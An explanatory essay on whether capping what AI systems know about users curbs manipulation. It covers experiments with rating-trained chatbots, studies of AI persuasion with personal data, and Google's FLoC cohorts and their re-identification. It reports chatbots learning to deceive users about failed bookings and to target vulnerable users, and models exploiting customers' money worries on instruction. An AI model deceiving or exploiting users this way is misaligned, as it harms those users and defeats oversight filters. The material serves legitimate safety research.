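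With the filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. It never mentioned that the booking tool had failed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compares this to whack-a-mole because, as long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form makes room for another that may be harder to detect.

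### What the chatbot needed to know

Companies also train chatbots on the judgments of paid raters. Williams and colleagues think these are in one important respect harder to exploit than users' ratings, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater who will score its reply. This is in effect an information cap that is already in use. Since the model cannot tailor its reply to one person's weakness, only tactics that work on average across all the raters are rewarded.

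The researchers argue for this comparison but did not test it by training a chatbot on paid raters. Such a test would also have trouble isolating the effect of information, because someone paid to rate a conversation about gambling is less likely than the gambler to want an excuse to continue. The researchers note that raters who hold their own conversations with the model are an exception, because they reveal things about themselves as they chat.

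Pooling would not remove tactics that work on most raters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human judgments led models to mislead the people judging them.

Another set of experiments comes closer to testing a cap. Reviewers had worried that a word like "gullible" made the exploitable users too easy to spot, so the researchers tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups. Half the users in these runs were exploitable.

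| What distinguished exploitable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Traits in the profile suggesting gullibility | The chatbot learned to target them |
| A liking for red instead of blue, listed in the profile | It learned faster than with the gullibility traits |
| No profile, but clear differences in the opening message | It again learned faster |
| No profile, and only subtle differences in the opening message | It struggled with one turn; with two, 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, against 20% with the others |
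| No profile, and identical opening messages | It could use only the user's next message; again 75% against 20% |

The favorite-color result weakens the case for any cap based on a list of sensitive traits. Such a list wouldn't include a red stethoscope cover, but the chatbot used details of that kind as readily as it used gullibility. However, the researchers had made color a consistent sign of who was exploitable. In real data, a harmless trait would usually be a much weaker clue, though a system that combines hundreds of such traits might do nearly as well.

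The last two rows show that removing the profile did not stop the targeting when users revealed themselves in conversation, though it made the targeting much less precise. The chatbot was 3.75 times as likely to be harmful to an exploitable user as to an ordinary one. Under differential privacy, a ratio that large requires a privacy budget of at least 1.3, well below the 5 or 8 at which the guarantee becomes nearly worthless.

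Precision matters more when exploitable users are rare. If they made up 2% of users and the chatbot could not improve on this ratio of 3.75, the harmful reply would have to gain about 13 times as much from each exploitable user as it lost with each ordinary one. At 50%, a gain of just over a quarter of the loss would be enough. The researchers also expect the figures to depend on the share of exploitable users, but they did not run these versions at 2%. A chatbot might also do better than 3.75 by withholding the harmful reply until it had stronger evidence that a user was exploitable, particularly in a long conversation.

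The other three settings had no profile to remove. In the political setting, the user's question revealed their opinion. The lie about failed bookings worked on everyone. The filtered version that discouraged people from booking used a personal detail, the worry about subtitles, but the user had just typed it. Carroll adds that a weakness everyone shares can't be hidden from the model, because it shows up in the ratings.

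### How far the results carry over

The experiments used simulated users. Asking vulnerable people to rate a chatbot that might encourage them to use drugs would raise ethical problems, and repeated rounds would be expensive. But the simulation fixes in advance how many users reward harmful advice and how strongly, which are the things one would most like to learn. An exploitable user in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement because the instructions required it. In most settings the same small model also played both the chatbot and the user, so some of what the chatbot learned may be specific to how that model rates text.

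Some of the settings were artificial in other ways. The booking tool never worked, and users in the advice setting who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. They defend the simulation by arguing that the behavior can emerge with very few exploitable users. If even a small minority of real users rate replies as the simulated users did, the 2% result is relevant to them.

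Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Longer conversations would also reveal more about each user, so a chatbot can probably learn more without a profile than these short ones show.

### Later work

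A brief search in December 2026 found no study that repeats this training with users' traits hidden or users pooled and measures manipulation again. The closest follow-up looks at instructions instead of training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, most of them much newer than Llama-3, the role of a company's customer assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended to a customer, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other. Every customer message contained a sentence that either disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite.

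Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Across the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. It had no such effect for customers who had nobody to talk to, and the models exploited customers who said they understood little slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. The models differed widely. For the newest Gemini model, the effects were 19.4 and 21.6 points, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the instruction.

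These results suggest a limit to the pooling argument, which relies on training to eliminate tactics that fail on average. A model that can work out from one sentence how to pressure a particular customer doesn't need to have learned the tactic from ratings. A cap on what the model knows about each user would have to withhold that sentence, which is often part of what the customer needs help with. The study can't show how much withholding it would achieve, because every message contained either the disclosure or its opposite.

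Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell exploitative sales pressure from the ordinary kind. The detectors were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models acting as judges managed at most 62% on average, which may help explain why filtering worked so poorly for Williams and colleagues. The trained detectors did worse on a type of vulnerability missing from their training data, a problem that a cap would not have. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 73, against 84 for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering every type.

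The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Williams and colleagues have published their code. One could train the therapy chatbot with 2% exploitable users, once with profiles and once without, and give both groups of users the same opening messages. With a single reply per conversation, the chatbot without profiles could not tell users apart. On a scale from 1 to 10, a reply can gain at most 9 points from an exploitable user, so by the pooling condition a harmful reply would raise the average score only if it lost less than about 0.18 points with each ordinary user. The ordinary users in this simulation want the opposite advice, so training should eliminate harmful replies.

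That prediction is approximate because the training method uses the best and worst sixteenths of conversations, not the average rating. Even at 2% of the population, exploitable users who gave top marks could account for up to a third of the best sixteenth. But harmful replies to ordinary users would be common in the worst sixteenth, which would train the chatbot against giving them. Over several turns the outcome is harder to predict, since users' answers would begin to reveal who is exploitable.

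## Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

Williams and colleagues relied on simulated users, but researchers have also tested, with tens of thousands of real people, whether an AI system is more persuasive when it knows something about the person. Most of these trials concern political opinions, and they measure persuasion in general, not manipulation. They matter for an information cap because a cap can remove only the advantage that personal data gives.

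Early experiments, in which people read a single message, gave conflicting results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) summarize three in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant benefit. Matz and others found that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Simchon and others had ChatGPT reword political advertisements to suit different personalities, which made them slightly more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results may differ because researchers use the personal data in different ways.

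### The 81.2% figure

The most quoted number comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the same study. In it, 900 people held short text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

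The outcome was the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterwards. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
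| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effects of replacing a human debater with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data shows how much the data contributed. The ratio of the odds with the data to those without it is 1.812/1.219, or 1.487, a 48.7% increase.

The 2025 article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. They now caution against attributing GPT-4's advantage entirely to personalization, because its general persuasive ability may explain much of it.

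The trial had 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, too few to settle whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. If the true effect were 48.7%, a trial would need about 350 debates per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) had already read too much into the result. It noted that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform humans when it lacked personal information, and inferred that personalization was crucial. But one version can reach statistical significance while the other misses it, even if the difference between them is small or due to chance.

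In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) correctly identify the comparison group as human but still credit the full 81.2% to personalization. To decide how many participants their own trial needed, they converted that figure to an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, using d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π. The 48.7% would give 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect. Their trial had 835 participants and compared ways of training a persuasive model. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's profile, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of personalization, but GPT-4's personalized texts moved opinions no further than a neutral text.

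### A much larger trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. Most then talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the policy again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model used a participant's personal data, so the study compares AI persuasion with and without that data, rather than AI with human debaters.

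They tried three methods of personalization:

1. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's prompt.

2. They trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts. These included age, gender, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

3. They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of 12 or 20 possible replies will move the person furthest, and gave it all of the same data.

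Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect without personalization at 8.5 points, so personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive, a much smaller gain than other changes produced.

| Change | Points added |
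|---|---|
| Using the participant's personal data | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a reward model pick each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the last row probably reflects post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Much of what made the models more persuasive seems to have worked by putting more information into the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared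 with 78% under other instructions.

This result is consistent with Salvi and colleagues' trial. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, 0.43 points is equivalent to a rise of about 3% in the odds by Dalmiere and colleagues' formula. That is inside the interval in the correction, which covered almost anything from no effect to a very large one. The larger trial puts the effect at the bottom of that range, at least for British political opinions and the kinds of data it used.

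### Wrong profiles, hidden sensors and advertisements

A cap that adds noise will give the system wrong information about some users. Two donation experiments suggest that wrong information can be worse for a persuader than none. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short posts asking for donations and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

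Posts written for the wrong profile did worse than generic ones in the first experiment (658 participants), and posts written for the right profile did better than generic ones in the second (642 participants). GPT-4.5's posts raised more money than the human-written ones in both experiments, though the differences were small in absolute terms. The wrong profiles were nearly opposites of the right ones, so a milder mismatch would presumably have a smaller effect.

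If a cap uses randomized response with ε = 1 to report whether a user is religious, the report is wrong 27% of the time. A persuader who trusts it will send more than a quarter of users a message that may put them off, and one who allows for the errors will often fall back on the generic message. The errors therefore make the label somewhat less useful to the persuader, and also to a charity, a doctor or anyone else with an honest reason to tailor a message.

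A small study of physical signals found that personal information made AI persuasion much more effective than the studies above did. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how the person's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn. Participants learned of this only halfway through the session. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with signals and 26% of those without.

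This result is less reliable than the 0.43 points. The sample was tiny, and the chatbot with signals also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose its tone accordingly, which the chatbot without signals lacked. The chatbot with signals also asked fewer questions, with 68% of its replies containing one, against 92% without signals. A chatbot with the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate would have been a better comparison. If the effect is real, a cap would have to cover sensors as well as stored profiles, because the information arises during the conversation and describes a passing state, not a lasting trait.

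Research on advertisements mostly compares AI-written ads with human-written ones, rather than personalized ads with generic ones. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to choose between ads by AI and by human experts, both written to suit people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a second study, 800 people saw ads built on general principles such as authority and popularity, and chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. The difference between these results doesn't show that AI does better without personalization, because the second study also added images and used different tasks, and neither study compared a personalized ad with a generic one.

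| Trial | Participants | Personal data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Human debaters without the facts | +81.2% odds of greater agreement |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | +48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Rating and reasons, with up to nine other facts | AI persuasion without the data | +0.43 points out of 100 |
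| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic appeals | Loss from the wrong profile in one experiment, gain from the right one in the other |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | Same model without signals or related instructions | +1.42 points out of 7 in rated persuasiveness |
| Meguellati and colleagues | 400 | Personality | Human experts using the same data | 51.1% preferred the AI's version |

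### How strong AI persuasion is in general

Limiting personal data does less to prevent manipulation if a system depends less on that data to persuade people. Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was especially persuasive at all. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders from studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference. The AI received personal data in only one of these comparisons, which came from Salvi and colleagues' trial.

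Newer models have surpassed that result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They told the models to persuade by providing information. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a possible £1. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that once raised funds for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

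The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. A system could therefore manipulate people by confidently making many false claims. This manipulation would be uniform across users, so a cap on personal data cannot prevent it.

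Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven recent AI models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

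All these participants had agreed to have a conversation on a topic someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who used a chatbot more or less as they pleased. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

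Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly income of $1,500, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics.

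Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. A passing remark is probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people whom the chatbot did reach was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave it more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

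The covert chatbot had plenty of personal information. Participants who already used another AI assistant were asked to bring a summary of their preferences from it, and the chatbot's hidden instructions depended on each person's earlier opinion. The chatbot still wasn't very persuasive, but the trial cannot show what the information contributed, because people in the other groups had supplied the same kind of summary.

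### What a cap would take away

One reading of these trials is that AI is so persuasive without personal data that capping the data would make little difference. Withholding all the personal data in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial would have reduced the average effect from about 8.9 points to 8.5. When they limited the AI to human speed and length in 2026, the effect fell by 4.2 points. If the only aim were to make AI less persuasive about politics, limiting its output would work better than limiting its access to personal data.

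The 2025 trial's comparison of persuasion methods supports this reading. The researchers told some models to ask about the person's views and listen before arguing, and others to appeal to the person's moral values. Both methods depend on knowing the person, and both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In political arguments, much the same facts may work on most people, which would leave little for targeting to add.

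Even then, a cap could help deter covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot were more likely to think it biased and were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. In the pooling condition, this lost goodwill is part of l, the loss from people on whom a tactic doesn't work. A company might avoid much of this loss by targeting users who are easily persuaded and slow to notice, but it can't do that if it has to treat everyone alike. Velez and colleagues also suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking how a chatbot's answers to the same questions change. Such checks are more reliable when the auditors get the same answers as everyone else.

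### What a chatbot learns from the conversation

The trials may instead understate the value of personal information, partly because a chatbot without a profile still adapts to the person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial, the "non-personalized" models could read everything the participant typed over an average of seven turns. The simplest version of personalization added the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, which many people would state in their first message or two anyway. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having personal data in addition to the conversation, and are weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be if it knew nothing about the person.

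A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. Fixed messages, which could not respond to the reader, therefore achieved about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Some of the difference presumably comes from answering the person's own objections, but a nine-minute conversation also contains more information and holds people's attention for longer. Three points or so is therefore probably a generous estimate of what adapting to the person adds.

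For ordinary political persuasion, this objection weakens the first reading but doesn't overturn it. Adapting to the conversation could add several times as much persuasion as the profile does and still account for less than half of the total. The objection also shows that a cap would have to cover what the system learns in conversation. Removing only the profile would leave the larger part of personalization's effect in place, much as the therapy chatbot could still target users after it lost their profiles.

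A trial could separate the effect of knowing a person's details from the effect of knowing their general objection. One chatbot would receive each participant's full messages, and another would receive only a label showing which of ten common objections the person had raised. Both could hold conversations of the same length with the same number of claims. The difference in persuasion would show how much the details add, and how much limiting what a chatbot learns from the conversation itself could reduce its persuasiveness.

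### Small averages and susceptible people

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Personalization would add 0.43 points on average if it moved everyone by 0.43 points, or if it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else. A uniform shift that small would hardly matter to anyone, but the larger shift could be serious for the people affected. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from a trial that reports only the average.

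Gains and losses can also cancel out. The donation experiments suggest that tailored messages sometimes put people off. Suppose personalization adds 4 points for half of a system's users and subtracts 3.14 for the other half. The average effect is again 0.43 points, which is what a trial that personalizes at random would estimate. But a system with data on which users respond well can personalize only for them and gain 2 points on average. If dᵢ is the difference that personalization makes to person i, the trial estimates the average of dᵢ. A system that personalizes only when dᵢ is positive gains the average of max(dᵢ, 0), which is never smaller and may be much larger.

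The reward model in the 2025 trial is some evidence against this possibility. It could use everything the researchers knew about a participant to choose the reply it predicted would work best on that person, and personal data still added less than a point. But it could choose only among 12 or 20 replies that a model had written under a single set of instructions. If none of them exploited a weakness, knowing the weakness would not have helped. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment was not limited in this way, because repeated rounds of training changed the replies it was likely to write.

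Splitting participants into groups helps identify susceptible people only if researchers know which traits to split on. Even if a susceptible 2% all fell within one half of the sample, they would make up only 4% of that half. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups in their 2026 trials. AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across them, which suggests that it works on nearly everyone, though not equally. Velez and colleagues estimated a covert effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who did not, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Neither team varied personalization, so these comparisons don't directly measure its effect.

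The 2025 trial is large enough to rule out a big average benefit from the personal data it used, so capping personal data would be a weak defense against AI shifting public opinion on policy. Neither the 0.43-point result nor the 81.2% result is much help in judging whether a cap would protect a small minority from exploitation. For example, age, gender and party are poor clues to a gambling problem, and people with a gambling problem are not especially likely to be misled about taxes.

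Of these trials, Meguellati and colleagues' came closest to targeting a personal weakness. It tested advertisements for people high in neuroticism, and both the AI and the human experts used that trait. Ethical limits partly explain why no trial went further. Wei and colleagues hid their use of heart-rate data from participants for two conversations, but they kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money and safety, where knowing someone's weakness could do the most damage.

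## FLoC, Google's plan to target groups of browsers

In 2021, Google tested FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts) in millions of Chrome browsers. The plan was to cap the information advertisers had about each person. They would learn only which of 33,872 cohorts the person's browser belonged to, instead of following the person around the web.

Google designed FLoC to replace third-party cookies. An advertising company whose content appears on a web page can store a cookie, a small file with a unique number, in the visitor's browser. The company reads that number again on every other site that carries its content to build a profile of the sites the person visits. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) cites a 2018 estimate that many advertising and analytics companies could observe at least 91% of an average user's browsing history.

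### How a browser got its cohort

Google describes the version it tested in The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*. It worked in four steps.

1. The browser listed the sites its user had visited in the past seven days. It used only domain names, such as example.com, and only sites that carried advertising or asked for the cohort. If there were fewer than seven, it reported no cohort.

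2. The browser turned the list into a code of zeros and ones with SimHash, a method that gives similar lists similar codes. Each domain name has its own fixed series of random-looking numbers. The browser added these series together, position by position, and wrote 1 where the total was positive and 0 where it was negative.

3. A Google server counted the codes of Chrome users who had chosen to sync their browsing history with a Google account. It separated codes starting with 0 from codes starting with 1, then split each group by the next digit, and continued as long as both halves kept at least 2,000 of these users.

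4. Google sent the finished list of cohorts to every Chrome browser, which looked up its own code. Sites could then ask the browser for its cohort number.

In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) illustrate the second step with five-digit codes. A person who visited Google, YouTube and Facebook gets 10011. If they had visited Netflix instead of Facebook, the code would be 10111. Two of the three sites are the same, so most of the totals keep their sign and only one digit changes.

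A cohort number means nothing by itself, but a site can observe how people with that number behave. In its developer documentation, Google suggested showing ads to cohorts that often visited the advertiser's site, and recommending articles that were popular with a reader's cohort. It also suggested training a model to predict from the cohort how likely a user was to buy, so that advertisers could decide how much to bid to show them an ad.

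The trial ran from March 30 to July 13, 2021, in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. Google enrolled 0.5% of eligible users. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Google enrolled people without notifying them, and they could opt out only by disabling third-party cookies.

### Google's case for cohorts

Google argued in *Building a privacy-first future for web advertising* (2021) that FLoC would hide individuals "in the crowd" and keep their browsing history on their own devices. In its proposal, *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, Google conceded that a site where people log in with an email address could record their cohort along with the address. It considered this better than the existing situation, where companies could link the address to an exact browsing history.

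Google also wanted to protect the income of sites that depend on advertising. In a 2019 experiment by its advertising team, the 500 largest publishers lost an average of 52% of their revenue when third-party cookies were unavailable. Google said advertisers using FLoC could expect at least 95% as many conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) per dollar as with cookies.

The 95% figure came from simulations, run before the trial, of audiences such as cooking enthusiasts and people shopping for electronics. Google cautioned that results would depend on the audience and on how well the algorithm grouped people. Berke and Calacci point out that after the trial, Google published the number of cohorts but not how useful they had been to advertisers. They also cite studies in which targeted ads raised publishers' revenue by only 4%, so the amount of money at stake is in dispute.

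### The filter for sensitive topics

Members of a cohort that meets the minimum size can still share a sensitive trait, so Google added a filter based on t-closeness, a rule that limits how far a group may differ from the whole population. For each sensitive category of website, Google compared how often a cohort's members and users in general visited those sites. If the cohort's rate was more than ten percentage points higher (t = 0.1), its browsers reported no cohort number. The filter blocked 792 cohorts, or about 2.3%.

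Google took its sensitive categories from its existing advertising rules. According to Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*, the categories covered race, religion, political affiliation, sexual interests and personal hardships such as illness or a criminal record. A stricter threshold would have blocked more cohorts and left advertisers fewer to target.

T-closeness protects against manipulation better than k-anonymity because it can limit p, the share of exploitable users in a cohort. But a fixed margin of ten points allows a large relative increase when a weakness is rare. If 2% of all users are exploitable and the filter applies directly to that weakness, a cohort can still contain 12%. By the pooling condition, an exploitative tactic then needs to gain only 7.3 times as much from each exploitable user as it loses on each of the others, down from 49 times without cohorts. If a weakness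 affects one person in a thousand, the filter could allow a cohort in which it is a hundred times as common as in the population.

Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, written by Eric Rescorla in June 2021, gave further reasons to doubt the filter. (Mozilla makes the rival browser Firefox.) People disagree about which topics are sensitive, and people who visit a harmless site may also tend to visit a sensitive one. An average for a whole cohort can also hide a concentration within it. Suppose 60 of a cohort's 2,000 members are in serious debt, which is too few to trigger the filter. If 40 of the 60 are among the cohort's 200 French speakers, a site that can read the browser's language setting can identify a group in which one person in five is in serious debt.

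### How the groups came apart

The 2,000-person minimum applied to each week separately. People's cohorts change as their browsing changes, so a company that records their cohort numbers over several weeks can combine them to pick out smaller groups. Berke and Calacci illustrate this with six devices in cohorts of three, adapting an example from Mozilla researchers.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Sequence is unique from |
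|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Week 2 |
| 2 | A | B | B | Week 3 |
| 3 | A | B | A | Week 3 |
| 4 | B | A | A | Week 3 |
| 5 | B | A | B | Week 3 |
| 6 | B | B | B | Week 2 |

In week 1, every device looks the same as two others. By week 2, only device 1 has been in cohort A twice and only device 6 has been in cohort B twice, so a tracker can recognize both. Of the other four, two share the sequence A–B and two share B–A. In week 3, the devices in each pair are in different cohorts, so every device has a unique sequence, even though each cohort had three members every week.

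A tracker can use these sequences without third-party cookies. It stores each visitor's weekly cohort separately on every site that carries its content, which browsers allow even when they block tracking between sites. If the same rare sequence turns up on a news site and a pharmacy site, the tracker can infer that the visits came from one device. It can then rebuild an individual profile, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

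To find out how often this would happen, Berke and Calacci ran FLoC on a year of real browsing. The data came from more than 90,000 devices in 50,000 US households, whose members had agreed to let the research company comScore record the sites they visited. The researchers split the year into 305,312 four-week samples and computed a cohort for each week, using the same minimum cohort size of 2,000 as Google's trial. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence of cohorts after three weeks, and more than 95% did after four. Adding the user's home state, as a stand-in for technical details that a site can read from a browser, raised the figures further.

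The groups broke up so quickly because the number of possible cohort sequences multiplies each week. The data set was large enough for only about 100 cohorts a week, but 100 cohorts allow a million sequences over three weeks and 100 million over four. Real sequences vary less than that because people's habits persist, but they still vary enough to break up the groups. Google's trial had 33,872 cohorts, which allow more than a billion sequences in two weeks. Berke and Calacci estimate that the trial's algorithm ran on more than 100 million devices, so two weeks might have been enough to identify many of them.

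As FLoC gained users, each person became easier, not harder, to pick out, because the server used the added users to create more cohorts of the same minimum size. Berke and Calacci confirmed this by varying the number of samples and finding that the share with unique sequences rose as they included more.

Some companies didn't need to wait for a sequence of cohorts. Rescorla considers a tracker that can sort browsers into 8,000 groups by their technical details, a practice called fingerprinting. This isn't enough to identify anyone on the whole web, but in a cohort of 10,000 people it leaves an average of 1.25 people per group. A company that already knew a visitor's name could add the cohort to the visitor's file. The Hacker News (2021) cited a Digiday report that companies were starting to do this during the trial.

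Turati and colleagues later tried to reconstruct users' histories from their codes, using film ratings in place of browsing histories. For at least 30% of users, they recovered at least a tenth of the history. They also showed how an attacker could defeat the minimum cohort size by creating fake users whose codes match a real person's. The server counts the fake users as people and keeps splitting the cohort until the real person shares it with almost no other real people. This attack would have been harder in the 2021 trial, because the server counted only users signed in to Google accounts and did not redraw the cohorts as people's browsing changed.

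Every fix had a drawback. Berke and Calacci consider never updating a person's cohort, which would prevent sequences of cohorts but leave advertisers with stale information. Browsers could often delete the data that sites store, but this would also log people out and empty their shopping carts. Larger cohorts would slow identification but be less useful for finding people with particular interests. Google suggested updating cohorts at different times on different sites, so that trackers could not match the sequences.

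A permanent cohort assignment would also be a poor defense against manipulation. Someone who spent a month reading about debt would keep the resulting label indefinitely, even after paying off the debt.

### Cohorts that describe a weakness

Besides the leaks, FLoC would have let advertisers target vulnerable groups, even if nobody could ever identify a person from a cohort number. In *Google's FLoC Is a Terrible Idea*, published in March 2021, Bennett Cyphers of EFF warned that cohorts might directly reflect visits to websites about substance abuse, financial hardship or support for survivors of trauma. Advertisers already use targeting to sell high-interest loans and to make scams more convincing.

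Suppose a lender pays one cent each time its ad appears, and earns an average of 20 cents when the viewer is in financial distress and nothing otherwise. If 2% of people are in distress, showing the ad to everyone brings in 0.4 cents per view, less than it costs. Even if Google's filter covered this trait, it would allow cohorts in which up to 12% of people are in distress. At 12%, the ad brings in 2.4 cents per view. FLoC would have made the campaign profitable without giving the lender anyone's name.

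This example also shows why pooling works less well in advertising. People who have no use for a loan ignore the ad, so the lender loses little more than the price of showing it to them.

A lender could target people in distress without trying to identify them. A bidding model of the kind Google suggested learns from past responses which cohorts are worth paying for. If people in debt cluster in certain cohorts and respond to loan ads, the model will bid more for those cohorts, even without information about what their members have in common. Cyphers argues that such targeting would be harder to police than the existing kind, because an advertiser could plausibly claim to target people only by their behavior.

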